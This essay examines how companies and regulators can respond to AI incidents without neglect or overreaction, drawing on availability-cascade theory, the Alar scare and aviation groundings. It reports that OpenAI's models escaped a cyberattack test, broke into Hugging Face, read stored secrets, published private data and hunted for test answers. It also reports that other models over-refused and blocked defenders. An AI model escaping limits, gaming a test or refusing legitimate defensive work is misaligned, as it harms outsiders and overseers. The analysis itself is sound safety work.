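# Responding in proportion to AI incidents: how to avoid both overcorrection and neglect

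## The cycle of neglect and overreaction

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its limits. A company, regulator or legislature responding to an incident must decide which systems to stop, which rules to add, and how long to keep these measures in place. Aviation, finance and the chemical industry have faced such decisions for much longer than AI developers have, and critics often say that all three swing between doing too little and doing too much.

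Critics describe a cycle with four stages. In a quiet period, protection weakens because safeguards cost money every month, while their benefit is accidents that don't happen. Then a vivid failure occurs, and a burst of rules and restrictions follows. Finally, attention fades, budgets and enforcement loosen, and the next quiet period begins. *Neglect* means leaving a known risk with less protection than its size warrants, usually because nothing has gone wrong lately. *Overcorrection* means a response whose burdens outweigh the reduction in risk, or one that guards against a repeat of the last failure but weakens protection against larger risks.

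The supposed cause of the swing is the *availability heuristic*, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A disaster from last week comes to mind far more easily than a danger that has not struck for thirty years. When people also pass the alarm on to one another, they can set off an *availability cascade*, in which a belief about a risk seems truer the more people repeat it.

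The cycle of neglect and overreaction is a hypothesis, and each of its steps needs to be tested separately. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on regulation after disasters, start from the financial panic of 2008, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010 and the Fukushima reactor meltdowns of March 2011. In their account, extraordinary public attention brings criticism of the existing regulators and demands for action. Agencies, legislative committees, scholars and official commissions then investigate and debate what adjustments, "if any", governments should make. Some crises end without reform. When a burst of reform does follow, it doesn't prove overcorrection, because a disaster can reveal that everyone had underestimated the risk.

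### Three errors that "overreaction" runs together

People who call a response an overreaction may mean that it does too much, that it fixes the wrong thing, or that it neglects other risks. Each mistake needs a different remedy.

Suppose a company expects one kind of failure to cost it $2 million a year on average, and a new control would halve that. The control is worth up to $1 million a year. If it costs $3 million a year in delayed work, the company is doing too much and should look for a cheaper or narrower control.

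Now suppose the control does not address the cause of these failures. The expected loss stays at $2 million however much the company spends on it. Scaling back the control would waste less money but would not reduce the loss. The company may well also be doing too little about the real cause, so "overreaction" is a poor name for this mistake.

Finally, suppose the control works and costs only $500,000, but the engineers who build it stop working on another risk, whose expected loss rises from $4 million to $5 million. The company gains $1 million from the control, but pays $500,000 for it and loses $1 million on the other risk, so it ends the year $500,000 worse off. Anyone who inspected only the control would call it a success. When one risk dominates and takes money, staff or attention away from others, the effect is called *crowding out*.

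A control can also do damage directly. Reducing one risk can raise another, which is called a *risk trade-off*. A common example in AI development is *over-refusal*, in which a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones because they resemble dangerous ones.

All these calculations need an estimate of how often the failure happens. That estimate depends on the *exposure*, which is the amount of use, such as flights, requests or hours of operation, during which the incidents occurred. A crash gets the same headline whether the rate is one in a thousand flights or one in ten million.

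### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The main AI case became public in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, said that its own models had done it during an internal test of their ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and had meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and, with no human directing the attack, went looking for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

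The dates matter for judging the response:

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- 27 June: a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.
- 9 to 13 July: the attack itself, in the timeline that Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, drew up for Fortune.
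- 16 and 21 July: the two disclosures. OpenAI connected its models to the breach only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.
- 27 July: Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its full technical report, together with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of it.

The models gained access to a good deal but, so far as anyone has found, did little damage. According to Hugging Face's later findings, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the test. The only customer records they read were operational metadata about searches. No other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

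Inside Hugging Face, the models ran their own code on 41 production servers, Axios reported, and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post from August, usefully argues that access, modification and publication each need a separate sentence. The models obtained write permission for Hugging Face's software, but the company found no unauthorised change that had shipped. However, OpenAI later disclosed that some agents had published private evaluation data by copying it into a public dataset.

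OpenAI's models also got into four accounts on four outside services, and into OpenAI's own research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) described the direct damage in July as limited monetary harm and no physical injury. The fuller August account showed that the attack had reached further than previously known, but it reported no injuries.

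The breach counts as an incident both because the models caused harm and because they acted outside their limits. Acting outside the limits is enough by itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions a separate case, which OpenAI had described the day before its admission. The company paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That was also an incident, whether or not it harmed anyone.

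A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes one. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Check Point found a hidden way to get data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Check Point told OpenAI privately, OpenAI fixed the gap on 20 February, and nobody found evidence of real abuse.

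Near misses and harmless incidents can warn of risks before anyone is hurt, but developers are legally required to report few of them. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories require actual harm. They doubt that even the Hugging Face breach clearly fits the fourth, which concerns models that deceive their developer.

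### How far the case fits the cycle

OpenAI's own account shows neglect before the breach. The company already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and ran it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitoring with knowledge of the incident. Separately, OpenAI concedes that some of the signals it missed in May and June should have led to an earlier response.

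Politicians, though, had been paying attention to AI in the preceding weeks. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in June President Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release. The government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had been forced to withdraw two models over fears that hackers would use them. These measures all concerned public release, but the breach happened earlier, during a company's own testing. Protection against AI-driven hacking was therefore growing around public releases while it stayed weak in internal testing, so a simple account of quiet followed by alarm is incomplete.

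The burst began the day after OpenAI's admission, when two members of Congress unveiled a bill. By the following week, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described dozens of companies campaigning against a possible ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although OpenAI's models were not open-weight. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

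OpenAI also imposed strict controls on its own infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it patched the flaws. That comes close to an *interim measure*, a restriction imposed at once, with an end date or written conditions for lifting it. (The counterpart in legislation is a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.) By late August OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models, put its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). It did not say what those people had worked on before. Moving them would be crowding out if they had been working on another protection, such as preventing biological misuse, but not if they had been building products.

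Fewer than five months had passed by early December 2026, which is too short a time to tell whether the cycle will reach its last stage, in which attention fades and the new protections are lost as a result.

### A warning or a lapse

What made the breach so hard to respond to is that well-informed people disagreed about what kind of event it was.

Many took the incident as a warning of much worse, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) extended the warning to utilities, hospitals and financial firms. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the breach had struck another AI company and not ordinary people. On this view, the harm was small only because of where the answers happened to be. Fortune (2026) noted that officials had for years dismissed predictions of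 such an event, and that some experts had thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would move them to act.

Others saw an ordinary security lapse, unusual only because an AI caused it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for security professionals, stressed that the safeguards were off deliberately and that only the autonomy was new, not the techniques. It also advised readers to treat OpenAI's framing as marketing until somebody corroborated it. At a panel described in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, Ciaran Martin, who directs the institute's network of security leaders, called the event a failure of testing and containment and warned against setting policy in a panic. The legal scholar Klonick (2026) went further in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She argued that the dramatic reading suits OpenAI, because an apology for a model too capable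 to contain also advertises the model, and because it steers lawmakers towards switches for shutting down runaway machines. She thinks lawmakers instead need independent audits of how companies test, and liability when a test hurts a third party. Around the same time, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* raised the opposite concern, that few people seemed ready to face what had happened.

The August evidence supports part of each reading. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. This supports the view that the incident was a lapse, and it makes the July behaviour a poor guide to what ordinary users will encounter. But OpenAI also found that some training had rewarded models for probing and exploiting their surroundings,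 which supports the view that the incident was a warning, because poor containment explains how the models got out but not why they tried. The suspicion of marketing also looks weaker now that OpenAI has disclosed the alarms it missed and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, have issued a separate report on the models' behaviour.

None of this shows how likely a repeat is. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that one unusual test of a highly capable model with reduced safeguards gives no estimate of how often such incidents happen. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. These reports add to the number of known incidents, but the rate is still unknown because nobody has published how many such tests the companies ran. It is also unclear whether the incidents were becoming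 more common or the companies had just started looking for them.

People were citing the incident as a reason for stronger safeguards, but over-refusal also hindered the defenders. When staff at Hugging Face, the victim, tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender submitting attack data from an attacker. Forlini identified the models as Anthropic's. The team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

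Experience in AI and older industries has to show whether vivid failures make people overweight similar risks and neglect others, and if so, what responders should do differently. Counting the rules that follow a disaster can't settle this, because the rules may be worth having. Settling it requires a measure of the risk that doesn't come from the disaster itself, and a record of what happened meanwhile to the dangers nobody was discussing. Even if vivid failures clearly have this effect, that would not justify discounting every vivid event. If OpenAI had dismissed the July breach as a lapse, it would have had little reason to search its other tests, where it found that its models had got into a few more outside accounts.

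## How one failure comes to dominate attention

A failure can fill the news because many people examine it and separately conclude that it is serious, or because people copy one another's alarm. Anyone who has to respond needs to know which, because a thousand judgements are strong evidence of danger only if people reached them independently. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain the copying with a theory that combines one fact about individual memory with two about how people behave in groups.

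### From one person's memory to a shared belief

The process starts with the availability heuristic. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) reviews the psychologist Paul Slovic's measurements of its effects. Slovic told people that about 50,000 Americans died each year in motor vehicle accidents and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. They guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism and homicide, which make news, and too low for stroke, asthma and diabetes, which kill people one at a time. Similarly, sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade.

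Kuran and Sunstein use the word "cascade" only for cases where one person's alarm gives other people a reason to be alarmed. The heuristic alone does not produce this. If millions of people watch the same plane crash and each becomes frightened, they are reacting to the crash and not to one another. A cascade requires people to differ in how readily they believe a warning. Some believe it at once, others wait until a few people have accepted it, and the most sceptical hold out until nearly everyone has.

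People may go along with others because the others seem to know something. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person can make a private check that is right 70% of the time. Ames and then Barr each get a "dangerous" result and say so. Cotton gets a "safe" result. Each "dangerous" result multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3 (70% divided by 30%), and each "safe" result multiplies them by 3/7. Cotton's result therefore cancels one of the other two, leaving odds of 7 to 3, or a 70% chance of danger. Cotton, reasoning correctly, says "dangerous" as well.

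Cotton would have said this whatever the check had shown, so the next person, Douglas, learns nothing from it. Douglas is then in the same position as Cotton was, and so is everyone after Douglas. Once a hundred people have spoken, the evidence still consists of two checks, which together put the probability of danger at about 84%. Someone who counted just the first ten people as ten separate checks would put it above 99.9%.

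If the chemical is safe, the first two checks will both wrongly indicate danger 9% of the time (30% of 30%). The chance that a false alarm eventually takes hold is higher, about 16%, because when the first two people disagree, their results cancel and the next two start afresh. This assumes that anyone facing evenly balanced evidence reports the result of their own check. The starting odds matter a great deal. If only one chemical in ten were dangerous, the chance of danger after two "dangerous" results and one "safe" one would be just 21%.

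Everyone in this example is sensible and honest, but information is lost because they announce their conclusions without their evidence. If Cotton had published the result of the check, Douglas would have had three checks to go on. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a consensus of this kind is also fragile, because it rests on so little evidence that a small piece of contrary news can reverse it.

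People also go along with the prevailing view to protect their reputations. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may express concern anyway, to avoid looking weak on the environment if opinion turns. Suppose ten people check the chemical. Four find signs of danger and six find signs of safety, but the six decide it is wiser to say nothing. All ten results together would put the probability of danger at about 16%, but the public hears only the four, which put it at 97%.

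The aftermath of the TWA flight 800 crash, which killed 230 people in 1996, shows how quickly one failure can come to dominate attention. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that officials did not believe terrorists had caused the crash. But rumours were spreading and denying them seemed callous, so officials publicly treated them as serious. A new White House commission proposed extensive anti-terrorism measures within 45 days of its creation. President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month of the proposal, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year.

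Some activists, companies, journalists and officials try to start cascades by fixing attention on particular events to advance an agenda. Kuran and Sunstein call them *availability entrepreneurs*. Their motives may be selfish or generous, and most of them probably believe what they say. They can also do much good, because people may not act on a neglected danger until someone makes it vivid.

### The Alar scare of 1989

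Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About 1% of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989, Uniroyal, which made Alar, was halfway through a two-year study of rats and mice. Those exposed to moderate amounts of Alar had developed no extra tumours, but those exposed to high levels of UDMH had. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used these interim results to calculate that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer by the age of six.

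The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a red apple bearing a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned for ordinary consumers to hear the message from so many outlets in a short time that they could not avoid it, according to a statement that Kuran and Sunstein quote. Parents could not check an apple for themselves. Shops and school lunchrooms removed apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump.

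The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence and put the risk at one in 111,000, about 26 times lower than the NRDC's figure. By then demand for apples had already collapsed. Growers asked Uniroyal to withdraw Alar, and it stopped domestic sales by the end of the year. The industry lost at least $125 million in six months in Washington State alone. The EPA later lowered its estimate again, to one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

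Kuran and Sunstein think that concern for reputation explains much of the reaction. No official wanted to tell frightened parents to wait for more research, and the EPA announced that it would seek changes in the law to make suspect chemicals easier to ban. Their account draws heavily on a 1995 book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, and they note in a footnote that two other writers defended the science behind the scare. Growers also replaced Alar quickly, perhaps with something just as good. The strongest part of their account is that people acted on the first estimate, and the better one arrived too late to matter.

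### What Kuran and Sunstein proposed

Their remedies would slow the official response and add information that doesn't come from people repeating one another. A congressional committee with power over statutes and budgets would rank risks against one another. Outside scientists would review the evidence for a new regulation, anonymously if necessary, since scientists feel social pressure too. Agencies would weigh costs against benefits, and courts would strike down rules likely to do more harm than good. A White House office that already reviewed regulations would correct public errors about small risks and make sure large, ignored ones got attention. A public website would give the best estimate of each risk and publish surveys in pairs, one anonymous and one not, so readers could see what people were reluctant to say openly.

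Kuran and Sunstein's most contentious proposal concerned laws that let food producers sue people who spread falsehoods about their products. Twelve American states already have such laws, and Kuran and Sunstein gave them a qualified defence where the speaker knows the claim is false. They conceded that the laws might deter reports of genuine hazards. In AI that would do serious harm, because developers hold most of the evidence and outsiders often depend on somebody speaking up. The laws would also have been of little use in the Alar case, where apple growers did sue and a federal judge ruled that they could not prove the damaging statements false.

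The Alar case also casts doubt on whether expert review can stop a cascade once it has started. The EPA reviewed the claim and reached a far lower figure, but shops had already removed apples from sale, and Uniroyal still withdrew Alar afterwards. A review body would need to exist and have the public's trust before the alarm began.

### Doctors after a bad outcome

Kuran and Sunstein argued from cases. Two studies test the first step of the theory, the influence of a recent bad outcome, on doctors, who are trained and have strong reasons to decide correctly.

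Warfarin lowers the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used records from Ontario, Canada, to study 530 doctors who had a patient bleed on the drug and had treated other patients with the condition in the 90 days before and after. It compared each doctor's other patients in matched pairs, one from before the bleed and one from after, adjusting for the patients' own risks of stroke and bleeding. The odds that a patient received warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed. At that rate, a doctor who had prescribed it to half of these patients would now prescribe it to about 44%.

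Choudhry and colleagues' estimate is uncertain, ranging from a 38% fall to no change. If the fall is real, it is hard to defend as learning, because one more bleed adds almost nothing to what medicine already knows about warfarin. A doctor remembers the patient who bled but can't tell which patients the drug saved from a stroke.

Manasvini Singh found a smaller effect in childbirth. Her 2021 study covered more than 86,000 deliveries by 231 doctors (AAAS, *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions*) at two academic hospitals over 21 years (The Conversation, *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*). After complications in a vaginal delivery, a doctor was 3.6% more likely to switch to a caesarean for the next patient, and 3.4% more likely to switch the other way after complications in a caesarean. These doctors had handled more than 370 births each on average, so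 the latest one should have taught them little. Singh told UMass Amherst, her university, that switching after a complication offers no guaranteed benefit.

In both studies, individual doctors reacted to their own experience, with no crowd involved, and the effects were modest. If the heuristic alone affects experts this little, the social steps must explain much of the collapse in apple sales, though neither study tested them.

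### From one AI system to all of them

When an AI system fails, people also have to judge which other systems are likely to fail in the same way. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care the state had wrongly cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong too. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample that read a different story (4.81 and 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 and 4.78).

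The participants seemed to assume that algorithms are all much alike. When Longoni and colleagues told some of them that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the gap between algorithm and person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. The gap also vanished when a person would make the final decision. Knowing more about AI, as measured by a 16-question test, made no difference. An abstract on The Living Library, a website that collects research, proposes instead that people react more harshly to an algorithm's error than to a human's. But if people were harsher toward algorithms in general, the gap should have remained after they learned about the different contractors.

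These are opinions from paid online surveys, and most of the gaps were between half a point and one point, but these opinions may still affect what people do. In another of the studies, some parents read about an algorithm's mistakes and others read the same story about a person. Those who read about the algorithm said they would be less willing to apply for family benefits that an algorithm calculated.

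Generalising from one failure is a mistake only if the systems have little in common. American agencies build their own algorithms or buy them from various suppliers, so one agency's failure is weak evidence about another's algorithms. A failure is stronger evidence about other products that run on the same model, or about models trained in similar ways. Someone who had concluded from OpenAI's breach alone that other developers' tests were leaking too would have been right, as later admissions by Anthropic and Meta showed.

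People can also generalise too far from success. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper whose laboratory experiments found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They read too much into an AI's failure at tasks people find easy and its success at tasks people find hard. A silly mistake can make a useful system look worthless, while an impressive result can make an unreliable one look safe and lead people to neglect its risks.

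### The failures that nobody remembers

Kuran and Sunstein chose their three detailed cases because the data illustrate their theory well. The cases are Alar, TWA flight 800 and Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. They also admit that vivid stories influence readers through the same heuristic they describe. Cases chosen this way can show that cascades happen but not how often. Measuring that would require listing failures without regard to what followed, then counting the ones that led to a burst of alarm or new rules.

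The share would probably be small. Longoni and colleagues cite a count of more than 370 incidents linked to AI and algorithms that the press reported in three years, about 140 of them in government. It is hard to name more than a handful that provoked a reaction like that of July 2026. Balleisen and colleagues, who studied much larger disasters, also acknowledge that some crises end without reform. Even people who have seen the evidence may carry on as before, as OpenAI's staff did after the alert on 27 June.

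Kuran and Sunstein suggest that publicity about the dangers of X-rays and driving changed behaviour very little, partly because everyone can see what they would lose by giving them up. The AIDS epidemic filled the American media in the early 1980s, yet in the late 1980s a significant share of gay men still had unprotected sex. Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, was different because a family could stop buying apples and lose almost nothing. This suggests that alarm leads to restrictions most easily when the people demanding them do not expect to give up much themselves. For AI, a ban on a kind of model that most voters have never used would be far easier to pass than a limit on the assistant they use at work.

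Cascades can also suppress concern. If everyone around them seems unconcerned, worried people may doubt themselves or keep quiet, and a serious danger may never reach the agenda. Kuran and Sunstein call the resulting mistakes "unavailability errors", but they discuss them in a footnote while describing three scares in detail, so a reader could easily conclude that overreaction is the usual failing.

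### Mistakes and values

Some people argue that a fear can be out of proportion to the number of deaths without being mistaken. In the late 1980s the EPA asked the public and its own experts to rank environmental health risks. The public put radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents among its top five concerns, and the experts did not rank either. It ranked indoor air pollution and radon last, though the experts rated them high. According to Sunstein, Slovic argued that ordinary people showed a "rival rationality", in which risk means more than the number of deaths. Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar argument at a 1994 hearing. He said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear power but feared a reactor more anyway, and he thought it presumptuous to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their minds.

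Sunstein replied that people in Slovic's own experiments got the death counts wrong, which is an error whatever their values. Kuran and Sunstein had already accepted that citizens may legitimately treat two equally deadly risks differently if they have accurate information.

The two positions can therefore be told apart by how people react when they learn the real figures. A parent who believed that Alar would give one child in 4,200 cancer, and who relaxed on hearing that the figure was one in 250,000, had made a mistake. Another parent might still have refused the apples because children were bearing a risk so that growers could profit, and that objection was not a mistake. Similarly, someone may think it worse for an AI system to break out of its limits than for an employee to do equal damage, without being mistaken about anything. A proportionate response would take that view into account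 and still correct any false belief about how often AI systems break out of their limits.

### Both sides of the AI argument

Sceptics of AI alarm can use the theory to support their case. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, published in September, Lind (2026) argued that existing laws, suitably modified, can deal with the dangers of AI. He wrote that there is no single "AI" to regulate, only tools with particular uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence. His argument is close to what Longoni and colleagues told their participants about contractors, and it is a fair warning against suspecting every system. It fits the July breach less well, because the models involved were still being tested and the trouble did not arise from their use in any one sector.

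The investor Marc Andreessen calls the theory of availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. His essay *Availability Cascades* describes politicians, journalists, professors and activists competing to set off cascades, mostly without success. The essay does not mention AI. Andreessen says that nobody can judge a topic's importance from the presence, size or absence of a cascade, so the theory gives sceptics little reason to dismiss fears about AI. He also counts start-up founders among those who try to set off cascades, so excitement about AI can spread in the same way as fear of it.

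People who are worried about AI can use the theory too. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a case in which global warming is serious but anyone who says so is treated as a fanatic, so people who privately agree hide their views and action comes late. Officials did dismiss predictions of an AI incident for years, so some of those who spoke up after July may have been saying what they had long believed. A sudden rise in public concern looks the same whether people are becoming alarmed because others are or revealing concerns they had hidden. Anonymous surveys from before and after the event could help to tell these apart, because private opinion would have stayed roughly the same only if people were revealing views they already held.

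### Signs of a cascade

Someone responding to an incident can look for a cascade before anyone knows how large the danger is. All the signs below could be present even if the danger is real, so they are reasons to seek independent evidence, not reasons to do nothing.

- Many reports lead back to one source. The Alar coverage rested on a single extrapolation by the NRDC. The July breach does better here, because Hugging Face, OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research each published findings of their own.
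- People change their minds one after another although no new evidence has come out in between.
- A correction arrives and hardly anyone adjusts, as with the EPA's figure for Alar.
- Doubters have to justify themselves at length, while people calling for emergency action do not.
- Colleagues say one thing in meetings and another in an anonymous poll. An organisation can run such a poll in an afternoon.
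- The event's name becomes a label for other things ("another Three Mile Island"), and the proposed remedies drift away from what happened. The July campaign over open-weight models is an example, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were not open-weight.

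## The first days: containing the failure with temporary measures

It can take days to find out whether the alarm after an incident is justified, but the responder has to decide within hours whether to keep the system running. They can stop it, restrict only the part that failed, or keep it running under closer monitoring. A stop or restriction should be temporary, and the responder should write down at the start how it will end.

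### When stopping pays

Suppose stopping the system costs $2 million a day and a repeat of the failure would cost $500 million. Each further day of running then has an expected cost of $500 million multiplied by the chance of a repeat that day. Stopping has the lower expected cost when that chance is above 0.4% (2 divided by 500).

Halting less of the work lowers the threshold for stopping. If the company could halt only the test that went wrong, at $50,000 a day, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the daily chance exceeded 0.01%. But this helps only if the fault is confined to that test, and in the first days the company may not know whether it is.

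The $500 million has to include harm to outsiders. If a company expected to pay only $50 million of it and considered only its own finances, it would keep running until the daily chance of that harm reached 4%. This is the main argument for giving someone outside the company the power to order a stop.

The chance of a repeat is usually the least certain number. Suppose the engineers think the failure was probably a fluke, with a 0.1% daily chance of a repeat, but see a 10% chance of a deeper fault that would make it 5%. The rule uses the average, which is 0.59% (90% of 0.1% plus 10% of 5%). That is above the threshold, so stopping is better than carrying on as before, even though the most likely figure, 0.1%, is well below it.

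There are also options in between. Suppose closer monitoring costs $0.1 million a day and halves the risk, while a partial restriction costs $0.4 million a day and cuts it by 80%. The table gives the expected cost of each response in millions of dollars a day.

| Response | If it was a fluke (0.1%) | While nobody knows (0.59%) | If the fault is deeper (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.50 | 2.95 | 25.00 |
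| Carry on under closer watch | 0.35 | 1.58 | 12.60 |
| Partial restriction | 0.50 | 0.99 | 5.40 |
| Full stop | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each of the three responses is the cheapest in one column, so finding out which column applies can save money. Suppose a permanent repair is 30 days away, and engineers could tell a fluke from a deeper fault in three days if the system were off. Over those 30 days, running the system as before would cost $88.5 million on average, a full stop $60 million, and the partial restriction about $30 million. Stopping the system for three days, then restarting it if the failure was a fluke or keeping it off until the repair if it wasn't, would cost about $24 million.

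A short pause can therefore save money even when the daily rule doesn't justify it. If the chance of a deeper fault were only 5%, the average daily risk would be 0.345%, which is below the threshold. The three-day pause would still cost about $22 million over the month, compared with $52 million for running as before. The saving depends on the engineers learning something in those three days. If nobody investigates, the company spends $6 million without learning whether there is a deeper fault.

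### How regulators ground aircraft

Aviation regulators have often decided how quickly and how strictly to respond to a danger. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally publishes a draft of a safety order, called an airworthiness directive, and invites comments. When a danger can't wait, it sends operators an *emergency airworthiness directive*, which binds them as soon as they receive it. Most airworthiness directives only require operators to inspect or replace a part by a deadline, without grounding any aircraft.

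Groundings can be narrow too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded the MAX 9s that had the same kind of panel, about 171 aircraft, until they passed an inspection. The FAA approved the inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines were flying the aircraft again two days later.

The grounding of Boeing's 787 in 2013 lasted longer because nobody knew what had gone wrong. On 7 January a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The FAA announced a review of the design but let the aircraft keep flying. On 16 January a battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. That day the FAA grounded the American 787s until operators could show it that the batteries were safe. Other regulators did the same, and all 50 of the 787s in service stopped flying.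 Boeing had predicted fewer than one case of a battery emitting smoke in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had two in under 100,000.

The 787 returned in late April, after just over three months, although investigators still had not found the cause. Boeing had listed about 80 possible causes and redesigned the battery to address them, with better insulation between the cells, a gentler charger, and a sealed steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA tested and approved the changes and required them on each aircraft before it could fly again. A year later a cell failed in another parked 787, and the damage stayed inside the box.

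The 737 MAX is the worse case. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In an internal analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years.

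An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA waited for evidence linking the two crashes before grounding the MAX on 13 March, which was too demanding a standard. The stopping rule needs only an estimate of the chance of a repeat, and two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months had already raised that estimate a great deal.

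The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one. Airlines had to install it, correct some wiring, train pilots in a simulator and test-fly each stored aircraft before it carried passengers.

With both the 787 and the MAX, the FAA kept the aircraft in service after the first event and grounded it after the second. Nobody died in the 787 events, so that delay did little harm, but the MAX delay led to 157 deaths. These two cases don't show that regulators should ground an aircraft after every first failure, because they are famous cases and regulators have kept many other aircraft flying after a failure that never recurred.

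### Restarting at OpenAI

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests too soon after an incident in July. On 4 July its agents' heavy activity crashed an internal service that supplied software packages to test environments. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, closed one route to extra privileges and rebuilt the service. The company then restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were again using the service to reach the internet and leave one another messages, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

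OpenAI explains that the people leading the response did not know about the messages or understand what the internet access meant, although another team had seen signs of both in late May. They had treated the crash as a broken service and fixed it without finding out what the agents had been doing there.

Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, called it reckless to keep testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). If OpenAI's account is right, the July restart happened more because one team's observations weren't passed on than because people knowingly took a risk. "Reckless" better describes the decision of 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

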